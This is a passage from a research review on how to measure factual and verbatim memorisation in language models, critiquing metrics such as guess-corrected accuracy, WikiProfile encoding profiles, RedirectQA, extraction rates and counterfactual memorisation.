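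The scenarios also differ in the models' internal computation. The researchers scrambled the subject's representation, restored one part of the computation at a time and measured how much each restoration recovered the answer. From these measurements, a small classifier identified the right scenario 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This suggests PRISM captures real differences, although the classifier may partly have learned to tell invented subjects from well-known ones.

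### The audit of 1,209 correct answers

Researchers who study how models retrieve facts often use 1,209 items from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and they have generally assumed that the model recalls all of them. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of the answers probably rested on heuristics. The prompt filter alone flagged 335, the name filter alone flagged 155, and both flagged the other 20. Separately, the team judged that GPT-2 XL was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the items because their page-view rates were below 1,000.

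These groups overlap by 172 items, so together they make up 703 of the 1,209. Another 478 items have popular subjects and triggered no filter, and the audit gives no page-view rate for the remaining 28. If GPT-2 XL had recalled only the 478, recall would account for about 40% of its right answers.

That figure could be too low, because a filter shows only that a cue was available, not that the model used it. It could also be too high, because CounterFact has one prompt per fact, so the audit could not apply the confidence criterion and some of the 478 may be lucky guesses. The filters also miss some cues. When asked about invented subjects, GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers that triggered none of the filters. For example, it connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

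Some correct answers are almost certainly not evidence of memorisation. For 22 items, scrambling the subject made the right answer more probable, so whatever GPT-2 XL had stored about the subject was evidently not helping. Other prompts reveal the answer, such as one that ends "professionally plays the sport of ice". Eight prompts contain the word "not", and GPT-2 XL got credit for completing one of them, "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", with "medicine".

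### Page views as evidence of memorisation

The count of 365 depends on how well page views predict what a model has memorised. Saynova and colleagues rely on the correlation between popularity and accuracy reported in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. That correlation was modest even for GPT-3. Using it as support is also circular, because it assumes that correct answers are memories, while the method is meant to show that they sometimes aren't.

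Page views also measure how popular a subject is, not how often text states a particular fact about it. An actor's page may attract thousands of readers even if hardly any text mentions where the actor died. And PRISM uses the same cut-off of 1,000 for GPT-2 XL as for Llama 2 13B, which has more than eight times as many parameters and probably memorised facts about more obscure subjects. A low page-view rate is therefore a reason to re-examine an answer, but it cannot establish that the model guessed.

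### How the answer format sets the guess rate

Guessing is easiest when there are few possible answers. Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, propose two measures of memorisation that do not account for this. They study models that take images as well as text, using WebQA, a test in which a retriever picks images and the model then answers a question about them. They treat a correct answer as a sign of memorisation if the retriever picked the wrong images.

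Their Unsupported Correctness Rate (UCR) is the share of questions that the model answers correctly among those for which retrieval failed:

UCR = (right answers after failed retrieval)/(all questions with failed retrieval)

When GPT-4o chose its own sources, it missed the right ones for 401 questions and answered 104 of these correctly, so its UCR was 104/401, or 0.26. The Parametric Proxy Rate (PPR) compares a model's accuracy with the worst and best possible retrieval:

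PPR = (accuracy with random wrong sources)/(accuracy with the right sources)

A PPR of 1 would mean that the model does just as well with the wrong images. Carragher and colleagues report these values:

| Model | UCR with random wrong sources | UCR with the UniVL-DR retriever | PPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 0.420 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2 | 0.260 | 0.438 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2, trained further on WebQA | 0.449 | 0.521 | 0.77 |
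| MH-VoLTA, trained further on WebQA | 0.595 | 0.616 | 0.82 |

They conclude that training on WebQA makes models rely more on memorisation. But the questions ask for a yes or no, a colour, a number or a shape, and a model can learn from the training questions which of these answers are common.

The dataset has 7,320 yes/no questions, 2,118 questions about numbers, 1,830 about colours and 565 about shapes. If the tested questions have the same mix, 62% of them are yes/no questions, and a model that guessed at random on those and got everything else wrong would score 0.31. A model that had learned which answers are common could do better. If it got 70% of the yes/no questions and 30% of the rest right, it would score 0.55 without having memorised anything about the objects in the questions. The 70% and 30% are hypothetical, but the resulting score is close to MH-VoLTA's 0.595.

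When given random wrong sources, GPT-4o and the original Qwen2 scored lower than the coin-tosser. They may often have declined to answer, or used words that were not permitted, when the images did not fit the question. Their low scores therefore show only that they gave fewer right answers without supporting sources, not that they had memorised less.

Carragher and colleagues point out another weakness of the UCR. It rises when the retriever improves, from 0.260 to 0.438 for Qwen2, although better retrieval should not add to what the model has memorised. They explain that images labelled as wrong often contain enough evidence to answer the question, so the model may have read the answer off the image.

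The published version, *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (August 2025), adds a comparison with text. It reports that the model answers from its parameters 15% to 25% more often for image questions than for text questions. One would want to know the guess rate for each type of question before attributing that gap to memorisation.

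### Correcting for guesses

If the guess rate is known, a tester can subtract the guesses. With perfect recall, r = 1 and the identity becomes A = s + (1 − s)g. Solving for the share of facts stored gives

s = (A − g)/(1 − g)

If accuracy is 0.60 and the guess rate is 0.20, the share of facts the model has stored is s = (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50. Out of 1,000 facts, the model has stored 500 and correctly guesses 100 of the other 500, which makes 600 right answers.

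With the correction, BERT-large's estimated memorisation rate is lower on LAMA than on WIKI-UNI, although its accuracy is much higher on LAMA. Always giving the most common answer to each relation would score 22.0% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. If BERT-large did this whenever it had not stored a fact, its accuracy of 30.4% on LAMA would correspond to a memorisation rate of about 11%, and its 16.5% on WIKI-UNI to about 15%. This calculation is rough because the answer that BERT-large gives most often when guessing may not be the most common one in the test, in which case the guess rate on LAMA would be lower and the memorisation rate higher.

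The assumption of perfect recall matters just as much. If the model in the first example produced only 80% of its stored facts, the full formula (A − g)/(r − g) would give 0.40/0.60, or 67%. Its accuracy of 60% would then understate the share of facts it had stored, and correcting only for guesses would lower the estimate further.

### Choosing facts that are hard to guess

Defenders of closed-book accuracy reply that a tester can avoid the problem by choosing facts with many possible answers. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 60% only to 59.9%. Guessing also makes little difference when the question is who wrote an obscure book. WikiProfile, a test described in the next section, filters out facts that a model could guess.

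This is a good reply for those facts, but a fact can have many possible answers and still be easy to guess. There are thousands of possible birthplaces, but a Swedish-looking name rules out most of them. The difficulty of guessing depends on how many plausible answers remain once the model has used the name and the sentence pattern. Removing guessable facts also means the result covers fewer kinds of fact. A memorisation rate for birthdays and book authors provides little evidence about official languages, which a model may have stored even though it could have guessed them.

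If a test keeps such facts, the tester has to estimate g, and can do so with subject-free prompts, as Cao and colleagues did. The tester replaces each name with a blank or a pronoun, takes the model's most probable answer and marks it against the original answer key. The score estimates how often the pattern alone yields a right answer. It leaves out correct guesses based on the name, so it will underestimate g for questions about people.

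Invented subjects can restore the name cue. Saynova and colleagues used them to collect examples, but a tester could also use them to measure g. The tester would replace each real person with an invented one whose name comes from the same language, and keep the reference answer the same. If an invented Swedish name replaces Astrid Lindgren and the model answers "Sweden", that counts as a successful guess. The estimate will be wrong if the model treats unfamiliar names differently, for instance by declining to answer, or if it confuses an invented person with a real one, as GPT-2 XL seems to have done with Nina Schopenhauer.

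Either estimate should be made separately for each relation. For example, a test might ask for 500 book authors, which the model never guesses correctly, and 500 official languages, which it guesses correctly three-quarters of the time when it has not stored them. If it scores 10% on authors and 85% on languages, the correction gives memorisation rates of 10% and 40%, or 25% overall. Using the average accuracy of 47.5% and the average guess rate of 37.5% would give only 16%. That figure is too low because the guess rate applies only to facts the model has not stored, and more of those are authors than languages.

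## The view that accuracy understates memorisation because stored facts go unrecalled

Correcting for lucky guesses gives the right memorisation rate only if a model produces every fact it has stored, which it may not. A model can correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. A tester who asked only for the band would conclude that the model had never learned the fact. On this view, the recall rate r is well below 1, so accuracy understates how much a model has memorised.

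*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* is named after two possible causes of a wrong answer. The model may not have stored the fact in its parameters during training (an empty shelf), or it may have stored the fact but fail to recall it when asked the question (a lost key). A larger model or more training text might fix missing facts, but neither will necessarily help a model recall facts it already holds.

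### Separating missing facts from unrecalled ones

The paper's test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. An automated pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts and wrote the questions. It left out answers that are easy to guess or that change over time, and it used Google Search to find and discard questions with more than one right answer.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. Two tasks test whether a model can produce this fact in conditions that resemble its training. In the completion task, the model continues the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off after "along with bassist". The contextual question gives the same opening and then asks for the bassist's name, which leaves fewer plausible continuations.

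Four closed-book questions omit the article. Two ask who the bassist was, and two reverse this by naming Paterson and asking for the band. Each pair has one question worded like the article and one in conversational language. The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a second language model graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It "encodes" a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks that include the article, and "knows" a fact if it passes all four closed-book questions. The standard for knowing is deliberately stricter, because the paper treats success in any one context as evidence that a fact is stored, but requires a model that knows the fact to give it in any wording and in both directions.

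The researchers tested knowledge both with and without thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not reason its way to the answer. The results sort the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the 13 models:

| Profile | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
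|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 85.2 | 56.7 | 35.3 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 13.0 | 28.9 | 32.8 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking | 0.5 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking | 0.9 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
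| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. With thinking off, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. Even with thinking on, GPT-5 had encoded three-quarters of the facts it got wrong. The paper concludes that the strongest models now get facts wrong mainly because they fail to recall them.

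The high encoding rates apply only to facts like those tested. These come from Wikipedia, a standard source of training text, and the paper describes them as relatively prominent. On the hardest of Li's questions, which even the best models usually get wrong, the models may not have stored most of the answers they miss.

In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share of all facts that a model encoded but did not recall without thinking rose from 13.5% to about 40%. The paper infers that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access to it. But the larger models encoded far more facts, and they also recalled a larger share of those facts without thinking. That share rose from 6% for the 1B model to 24%, 37% and 47% for the larger ones.

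### Rare facts

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found low accuracy on obscure subjects and took it to mean that models had not memorised the facts. WikiProfile found that the strongest models had encoded most rare facts but often failed to recall them. GPT-5 encoded 98% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 91% of facts from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 78% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 53% of the rare ones.

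By this measure, the smaller Gemma 3 12B encoded 74% of the popular facts but only 50% of the rare ones. The models first tested on PopQA were also mostly small, and they were trained less extensively than Gemma, so the older explanation may well have been right for them.

### Reversed questions

Models that learn a fact in one direction often cannot state it in the other, which is called the reversal curse. Li and colleagues used this pattern to choose their pairs of celebrities and parents. In WikiProfile, the direction follows the article's text, so the entity that comes first is the subject, and a reversed question asks for it.

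GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. In multiple-choice form, it did better on the reversed questions, at 91% against 86% for the direct ones. Eight of the other 12 models also did better on reversed questions in that form. The paper argues that a model with no stored link from Paterson to the band should struggle in either format, and that the reversal curse must therefore be a failure of recall.

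But multiple choice may not show this. Once "Love and Money" is listed as an option, a model can go from the band to its bassist, which is the direction it learned, and check whether the name matches. It can also rule out wrong options such as Friends Again, which the question names as the members' former band. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored a link from Paterson to the band, but better evidence that the fact is in the parameters in some form, which is what matters for a memorisation rate. A test that asked only the reversed question would miss it.

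### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four closed-book questions. Some gap between the two rates would therefore appear even if every question were equally easy. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one encoding task for 99% of facts and all four closed-book questions for 72%, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 98% and 72%.

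The assumption of independence exaggerates the effect, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. If passing the direct pair did not affect the chance of passing the reversed pair, 61% of the facts GPT-5 had encoded would have counted as known (0.83 × 0.74). The actual figure was only slightly higher, at 65%, so the requirement to pass in both directions accounts for a good part of the gap.

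Ordinary closed-book tests cover each fact in one direction, so GPT-5's 83% on the direct questions is a better estimate of r than 65%. If GPT-5 has stored 95% of the facts, recalls 83% of those and never guesses correctly, its accuracy will be about 79%. Accuracy then understates its memorisation rate by 16 percentage points, which is still a large gap but about half the 34 points suggested by the headline result. The same estimate is 87% for Gemini 3 Pro, 73% for Gemma 3 27B and only 35% for Gemma 3 1B, so a correction that assumed one recall rate for all four models would be inaccurate.

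The researchers checked whether their results depend on the pass mark. When they required nearly all of a model's answers to be right instead of more than half, Gemini 3 Pro was still counted as encoding about 95% of the facts, but its direct recall fell from 72% to 53%. Recall failures remained much more common than encoding failures, though measured recall depends on how consistent a model has to be. These checks leave the rule of one pass against four unchanged, so the objection about the definitions remains.

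Another objection is that the article may help a model work out the answer. The opening of the Love and Money article names the other members, the city and the year, which could narrow the choice of bassist. The pipeline removed facts that seemed guessable from the context, and this seems to have mostly worked, since Gemma 3 1B had the same articles and encoded only 14% of the facts. But a larger model is better at inference and has more background facts. Testers could measure the effect of inference by using articles about events after a model's training text ends, since any correct answers would have to be inferred.

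The completion task may also detect verbatim memorisation. If a model can produce Paterson's name only as the next words of a particular Wikipedia sentence, it has stored that sentence but has not memorised the fact. This could explain some of the recall failures that persist even with thinking.

### What thinking recovers

The researchers' main evidence that encoded facts are stored comes from models trained to think. In these models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but that the models could not recall without it, and only 5% to 20% of the facts that were not encoded. The facts in WikiProfile don't need several steps of reasoning, so the researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find an answer it has already stored.

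This comparison is suggestive, but the two groups of facts differ in more than whether the model stored them. The facts a model has not encoded are probably more obscure, and according to the paper, the model may also lack the related facts it would need to infer them. The strongest models also have very few unencoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode about 40, and thinking recovered around six of them.

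The pattern of gains fits the paper's explanation too. Thinking helped GPT-5 most where its recall of encoded facts was weakest, raising recall by 26 points for rare facts and 16 for popular ones, and by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for direct ones. The models also became more consistent from one answer to the next, which rules out the idea that thinking just makes answers more varied, with some of them right by luck.

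Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Thinking to Recall*. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of template questions like PopQA's. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The filler contains no facts, so the additional right answers must come from information already in the parameters. The extra text apparently helps because the model does more computation before it answers, although accuracy on SimpleQA Verified fell again when the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

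Real reasoning helped more than filler. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning when they counted a question as solved if any of many attempts was right. Recalling one fact seems to make a related fact easier to recall, though related facts could also help a model guess better. When the model's reasoning contained false facts, its final answers were more often wrong.

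Models may not fully use this ability by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they do not reason their best on recall questions unless prompted. Further training could improve this. A closed-book score for the same parameters therefore depends on whether thinking was on and how the model was prompted to think.

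### One fact under several names

A model can also fail to recall a fact because the question uses a different name for its subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but when the question called him Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, it answered "actor". The example comes from *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a test called RedirectQA to study such cases. Wikipedia redirects readers from alternative titles to the right article, for instance from "NYT" to "The New York Times". RedirectQA uses these redirects to vary the name in a question while keeping the relation and the correct answer the same.

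RedirectQA has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions, each pairing the article's title with another name. In a pilot study on PopQA facts, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. The counts show which way the answers changed:

| | Right under the article's title | Wrong under the article's title |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the other name | 4,285 | 608 |
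| Wrong under the other name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Pythia-12B answered correctly in 49% of pairs under the article's title, in 34% under the other name, and in 53% under at least one of the two. Trying a second name would thus have added only about four points for a tester who already used article titles, but about 19 points for one who used the less familiar name.

In the main study, whether a model answered correctly depended partly on which name the question used. This was true of all 13 models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Changes in spelling, punctuation or accents, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", made the least difference. Common errors such as "Christian Ronaldo" made more, and alternative names and abbreviations made the most. Initialisms such as NYT were especially difficult. Larger models were often more consistent, but not in every family or for every kind of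 name.

Not all of these changes are failures to recall the tested fact. A model may have stored that David Guetta is a DJ but never learned that Jack Back is the same person. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names belonged together, its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than chance. Guessing can also change the answer. The model said that José García Castro played baseball but correctly answered soccer for "Pepillo II", a nickname that may have suggested a footballer.

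Models seem to share some information between names. Nishida and colleagues counted how often each name appeared in the training text of the ten models for which this was possible. For questions that used the article's title, accuracy depended on how often the text mentioned the subject under any name. Once they allowed for that, the frequency of the title itself had little or no positive effect. A model apparently learns facts about Pelé partly from texts that use another name for him.

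### Why rewording made no difference in WikiProfile

RedirectQA might seem to contradict *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which found that rewording a question had no significant effect. Its 104 statistical tests compared formal and conversational versions of the questions, covering all 13 models with and without thinking, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

Both results can be true because the papers changed different parts of the question. WikiProfile's conversational versions generally reword the question around the name of the band or the bassist, whereas RedirectQA changes the name itself, which identifies the fact. Nishida and colleagues also tried a second wording for every question, and the differences between kinds of name stayed much the same. Neither paper tested prompts that state a false answer, where the wording may matter for other reasons.

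WikiProfile's tests compare how many facts a model gets right under each wording, while RedirectQA follows individual facts. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 facts right under each of two wordings, but 100 of each 600 are facts it gets wrong under the other wording. A comparison of totals will find no effect, even though the wording changed the result for 200 facts. WikiProfile's result suggests that rewording does not bias the overall score, but it does not show that a model can recall each fact under any wording.

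### Supplying the start of the answer

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect in 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first token of the correct answer and let it write the rest. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers longer than one token. For all but the three weakest models, the share was 40% to 50%. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the benefit did not come merely from starting the answer for the model.

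The cue gives away part of the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. To control for this, Sok and colleagues tested four models on questions where the right first token was not among the model's likely choices. They compared the right token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model assigned about the same probability. The models completed the answer more confidently after the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from a model with no relevant information.

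If a model was equally likely to favour either start when it didn't recognise the right one, the correction for guessing implies that it recognised the right start for 20% to 33% of the questions. Many of the errors that the cue corrects could therefore still be informed guesses. However, the control covers the hardest cases. For about two-fifths of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the right start was already among the model's own candidates, but the model had chosen another.

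### Hidden knowledge in internal states

All these tests rely on what a model writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked at the computation behind the answers, using Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which they chose because the answers are hard to guess. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing.

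They then ranked the answers in several ways and recorded how often a correct answer came above an incorrect one. Two rankings used the probability that the model would write the answer, one of them with an adjustment for length. Another used the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The last used a simple classifier, which the researchers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing a question and an answer. They trained the classifier on separate questions that the model could mostly answer.

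The classifier ranked answers better than every other method for every model and question type. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues call this advantage hidden knowledge. It was small for Llama because asking the model whether an answer was true already worked fairly well.

When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma never wrote the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked it first. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. This is unlikely to happen by luck when there are many wrong answers.

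The models' ordinary answers were right 21% of the time on average. Choosing the answer that the classifier ranked highest among the 1,000 raised this to 24%, and adding the correct answer to the list raised it to 32%. If the classifier detects stored facts, an ordinary closed-book test missed about a third of the facts that the classifier could identify.

That condition may not hold. Recognising a correct answer on a list is easier than producing it, and a classifier could learn general signs of a plausible answer, such as whether an author's name suits the language of a book's title. The researchers kept the test facts out of the classifier's training, so it could not have learned the answers there. But the model had written every answer on the list except the ones the researchers added, and those may have differed in form, as "Volvo Buses" does from "Volvo". Adding false answers in the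 same database style would show whether the classifier responds to an answer's form or to its truth.

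## The view that memorisation must be tied to particular training text

The views described so far treat every stored fact as memorised and disagree about how well closed-book accuracy counts these facts. Many researchers who study privacy and copyright define memorisation more narrowly. They say a model has memorised something only if its output depends on particular training text, such as the one page that gives a private person's phone number. They call the fact that Paris is the capital of France general knowledge, because so many web pages state or imply it that a model would learn it even if its developer left out any one of them.

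The choice of definition can affect the memorisation rate more than guessing or failed recall does. Suppose a model has stored 600 of 1,000 tested facts, recalls them all and never guesses correctly. Its accuracy is 60%, which equals the share of facts stored. If 560 of those facts appear in many documents and 40 appear in only one, only the 40 count as memorised under the narrower definition, and the memorisation rate is 4%.

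Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare this to psychologists' distinction between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and episodic memory, which holds particular events. They want models to have semantic memory without episodic memory.

### Extraction

The most common test gives a model the start of a training text and checks whether it continues word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string s extractable if the training text contains a prefix p followed directly by s, and

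f(p) = s

where f(p) is what the model writes after p when it picks the most probable token at every step. If the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. The tester needs some of the training text and a way to prompt the model, but doesn't have to train anything.

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models on passages from the Pile, the models' 825-gigabyte training set. They counted a passage as extractable if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did this for 40% of the passages. That is far above the share for the Pile as a whole, because the sample deliberately included many passages that the Pile repeats, and models reproduce those more often.

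A model can easily predict some continuations it has never seen. To estimate how many, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text. A GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. If this baseline is used as g, the guess rate in a closed-book test, the correction (A − g)/(1 − g) lowers GPT-Neo's 40% only to about 36%.

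Extraction also misses text that the model has memorised but does not produce, much as closed-book questions miss stored facts. For example, the GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters reproduced 33% of the passages when given a prefix of 50 tokens, and 65% when given 450 tokens.

Picking the most probable token at every step also causes misses. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Pythia 12B matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, then diverged because the correct 37th token was only the second most probable. Had it picked that token, it would have got the rest right. When the model instead sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, according to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation.

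Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts someone would need. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, a text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable when n attempts have at least a probability p of producing it once:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

With q = 0.162, 14 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The tester can calculate q without making the attempts by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens, but this requires access to those probabilities.

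Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 passages from a collection of Enron emails when it always picked the most probable token. With unlimited attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. A model might produce a text by accident if it gets enough attempts, so Hayes and colleagues also tested emails that the model had not seen. They counted an email as extractable if the model had at least a 90% chance of reproducing it within 500,000 attempts. By this measure, 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones were extractable. The unseen emails came from a different collection and may have been harder to predict, but the gap is large enough that most of the matches probably reflect memorisation.

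Word-for-word extraction is the standard measure of memorisation in research and in reports released with new models, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which applies a probabilistic version of it to books.

### Completing text the model never saw

A word-for-word match still doesn't prove that the output depends on the matching text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected the 50-token sequences it could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these sequences had near-duplicates or shorter overlapping fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern,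 such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated the effect in *Train Once, Answer All*. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 74.4% of the sequences in the experiment without having seen any of them word for word.

The result undermines the inference from "the model can recite this" to "the model memorised this document", which the narrower definition relies on. The distinction hardly matters to someone worried about a leaked phone number, who has little reason to care whether the model learned it from one page or from a near-copy.

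### Counterfactual memorisation

The most direct way to find out whether an output depends on a text is to train models with and without it. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Performance on a text x is the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. If models trained with a newspaper article predict 70% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 40%, the article's score is the difference, 0.30. The 40% reflects what the models could learn from other text, such as grammar, stock phrases and details in other reports of the same event.

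Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. The researchers could therefore use the same 400 models to score every document. In a collection of news articles, an old press release in capital letters scored 0.65 and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the collection contained near-identical notices about other companies.

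Nobody could afford to train hundreds of copies of a large current model. *TRAP* (2026) shows that comparing just two models gives an estimate that is correct on average if the texts each model sees are determined by choosing half of the data at random, though the estimate from a single pair is noisy.

Repetition has opposite effects on the two measures. Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduced a passage more often when it appeared more times in the training text. Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that counterfactual memorisation fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. If a tester removes one copy, the models can still learn from the others.

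The privacy researchers want a low score for the capital of France. But a low score is misleading for a novel that a thousand websites have copied, since every copy would score close to zero even if the model could recite the book. The tester could remove all the copies together, much as *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* removed every document relevant to a quiz question. However, removing every document that connects Paris with France would make the capital of France look memorised too. Whether a fact counts as general knowledge therefore depends on how much text the tester removes at once, which the formula doesn't specify.

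### Prior-aware memorisation

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper test that needs no retraining. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it has memorised that sentence, or because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name that it would readily produce in many contexts. Their measure counts a prefix p and continuation s from the training text as memorised only if

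P(s | p) > m and P(s | p)/P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability that the model writes s after p. P(s) is the average probability that it writes s after prefixes drawn at random from the training text (5,000 in the main experiments). If a continuation has a probability of 0.6 after its own prefix and an average of 0.2 after the random ones, the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) is 3. If the average is 0.0002, the ratio is 3,000, and the continuation is closely tied to its prefix. The tester needs token probabilities and a sample of the training text.

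The researchers set m to 0.01 for names of four tokens and 0.0001 for continuations of 50 tokens. They set n separately for each model, using continuations known to be easy to predict. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second, with the highest share among names. The ratio was 3.0 for "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" and 3,358 for "Autonomie Club" after "misguided members of the". Even among 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed, since a unique passage can still end predictably.

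Tiwari and colleagues compared their ratio with counterfactual memorisation for 50 sequences, which required retraining a small GPT-2 model without each one. The correlation was 0.71, which supports using the ratio to rank sequences, as they recommend, but still allows substantial error for any single sequence. The share that fails also depends on n, and they have validated the method only for base models.

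The ratio has a more basic problem when applied to facts, because a phrase can be rare after random text even though many documents support it in one context. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" with a probability of 0.9, and writes "Paris" after a random prefix with a probability of 0.0003. The ratio is 3,000, almost as high as for the Autonomie Club, although this is the standard example of general knowledge. Conversely, Leon Jaworski's ratio is low, but a tester who asked for the name of the special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal would normally treat a right answer as a stored fact. The ratio can filter out phrases that are common everywhere, but it does not measure how many documents led the model to connect a phrase with its prefix.

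### Memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure how much information a model holds about a text instead of sorting texts into memorised and not memorised. They use the fact that the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with that model's help. A text to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10 bits, and each doubling of the probability saves one bit.

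They then split what the model holds about a text into generalisation, which comes from learning how such texts work in general, and unintended memorisation, which is specific to the training set. A reference model stands in for general knowledge. With base-2 logarithms, their estimate of the unintended memorisation of a text x comes to

log(max{P(x), R(x)}/R(x))

where P(x) is the probability that the tested model assigns to x and R(x) is the probability that the reference model assigns. The result is zero if the reference model predicts the text at least as well. Generalisation is whatever remains of the total.

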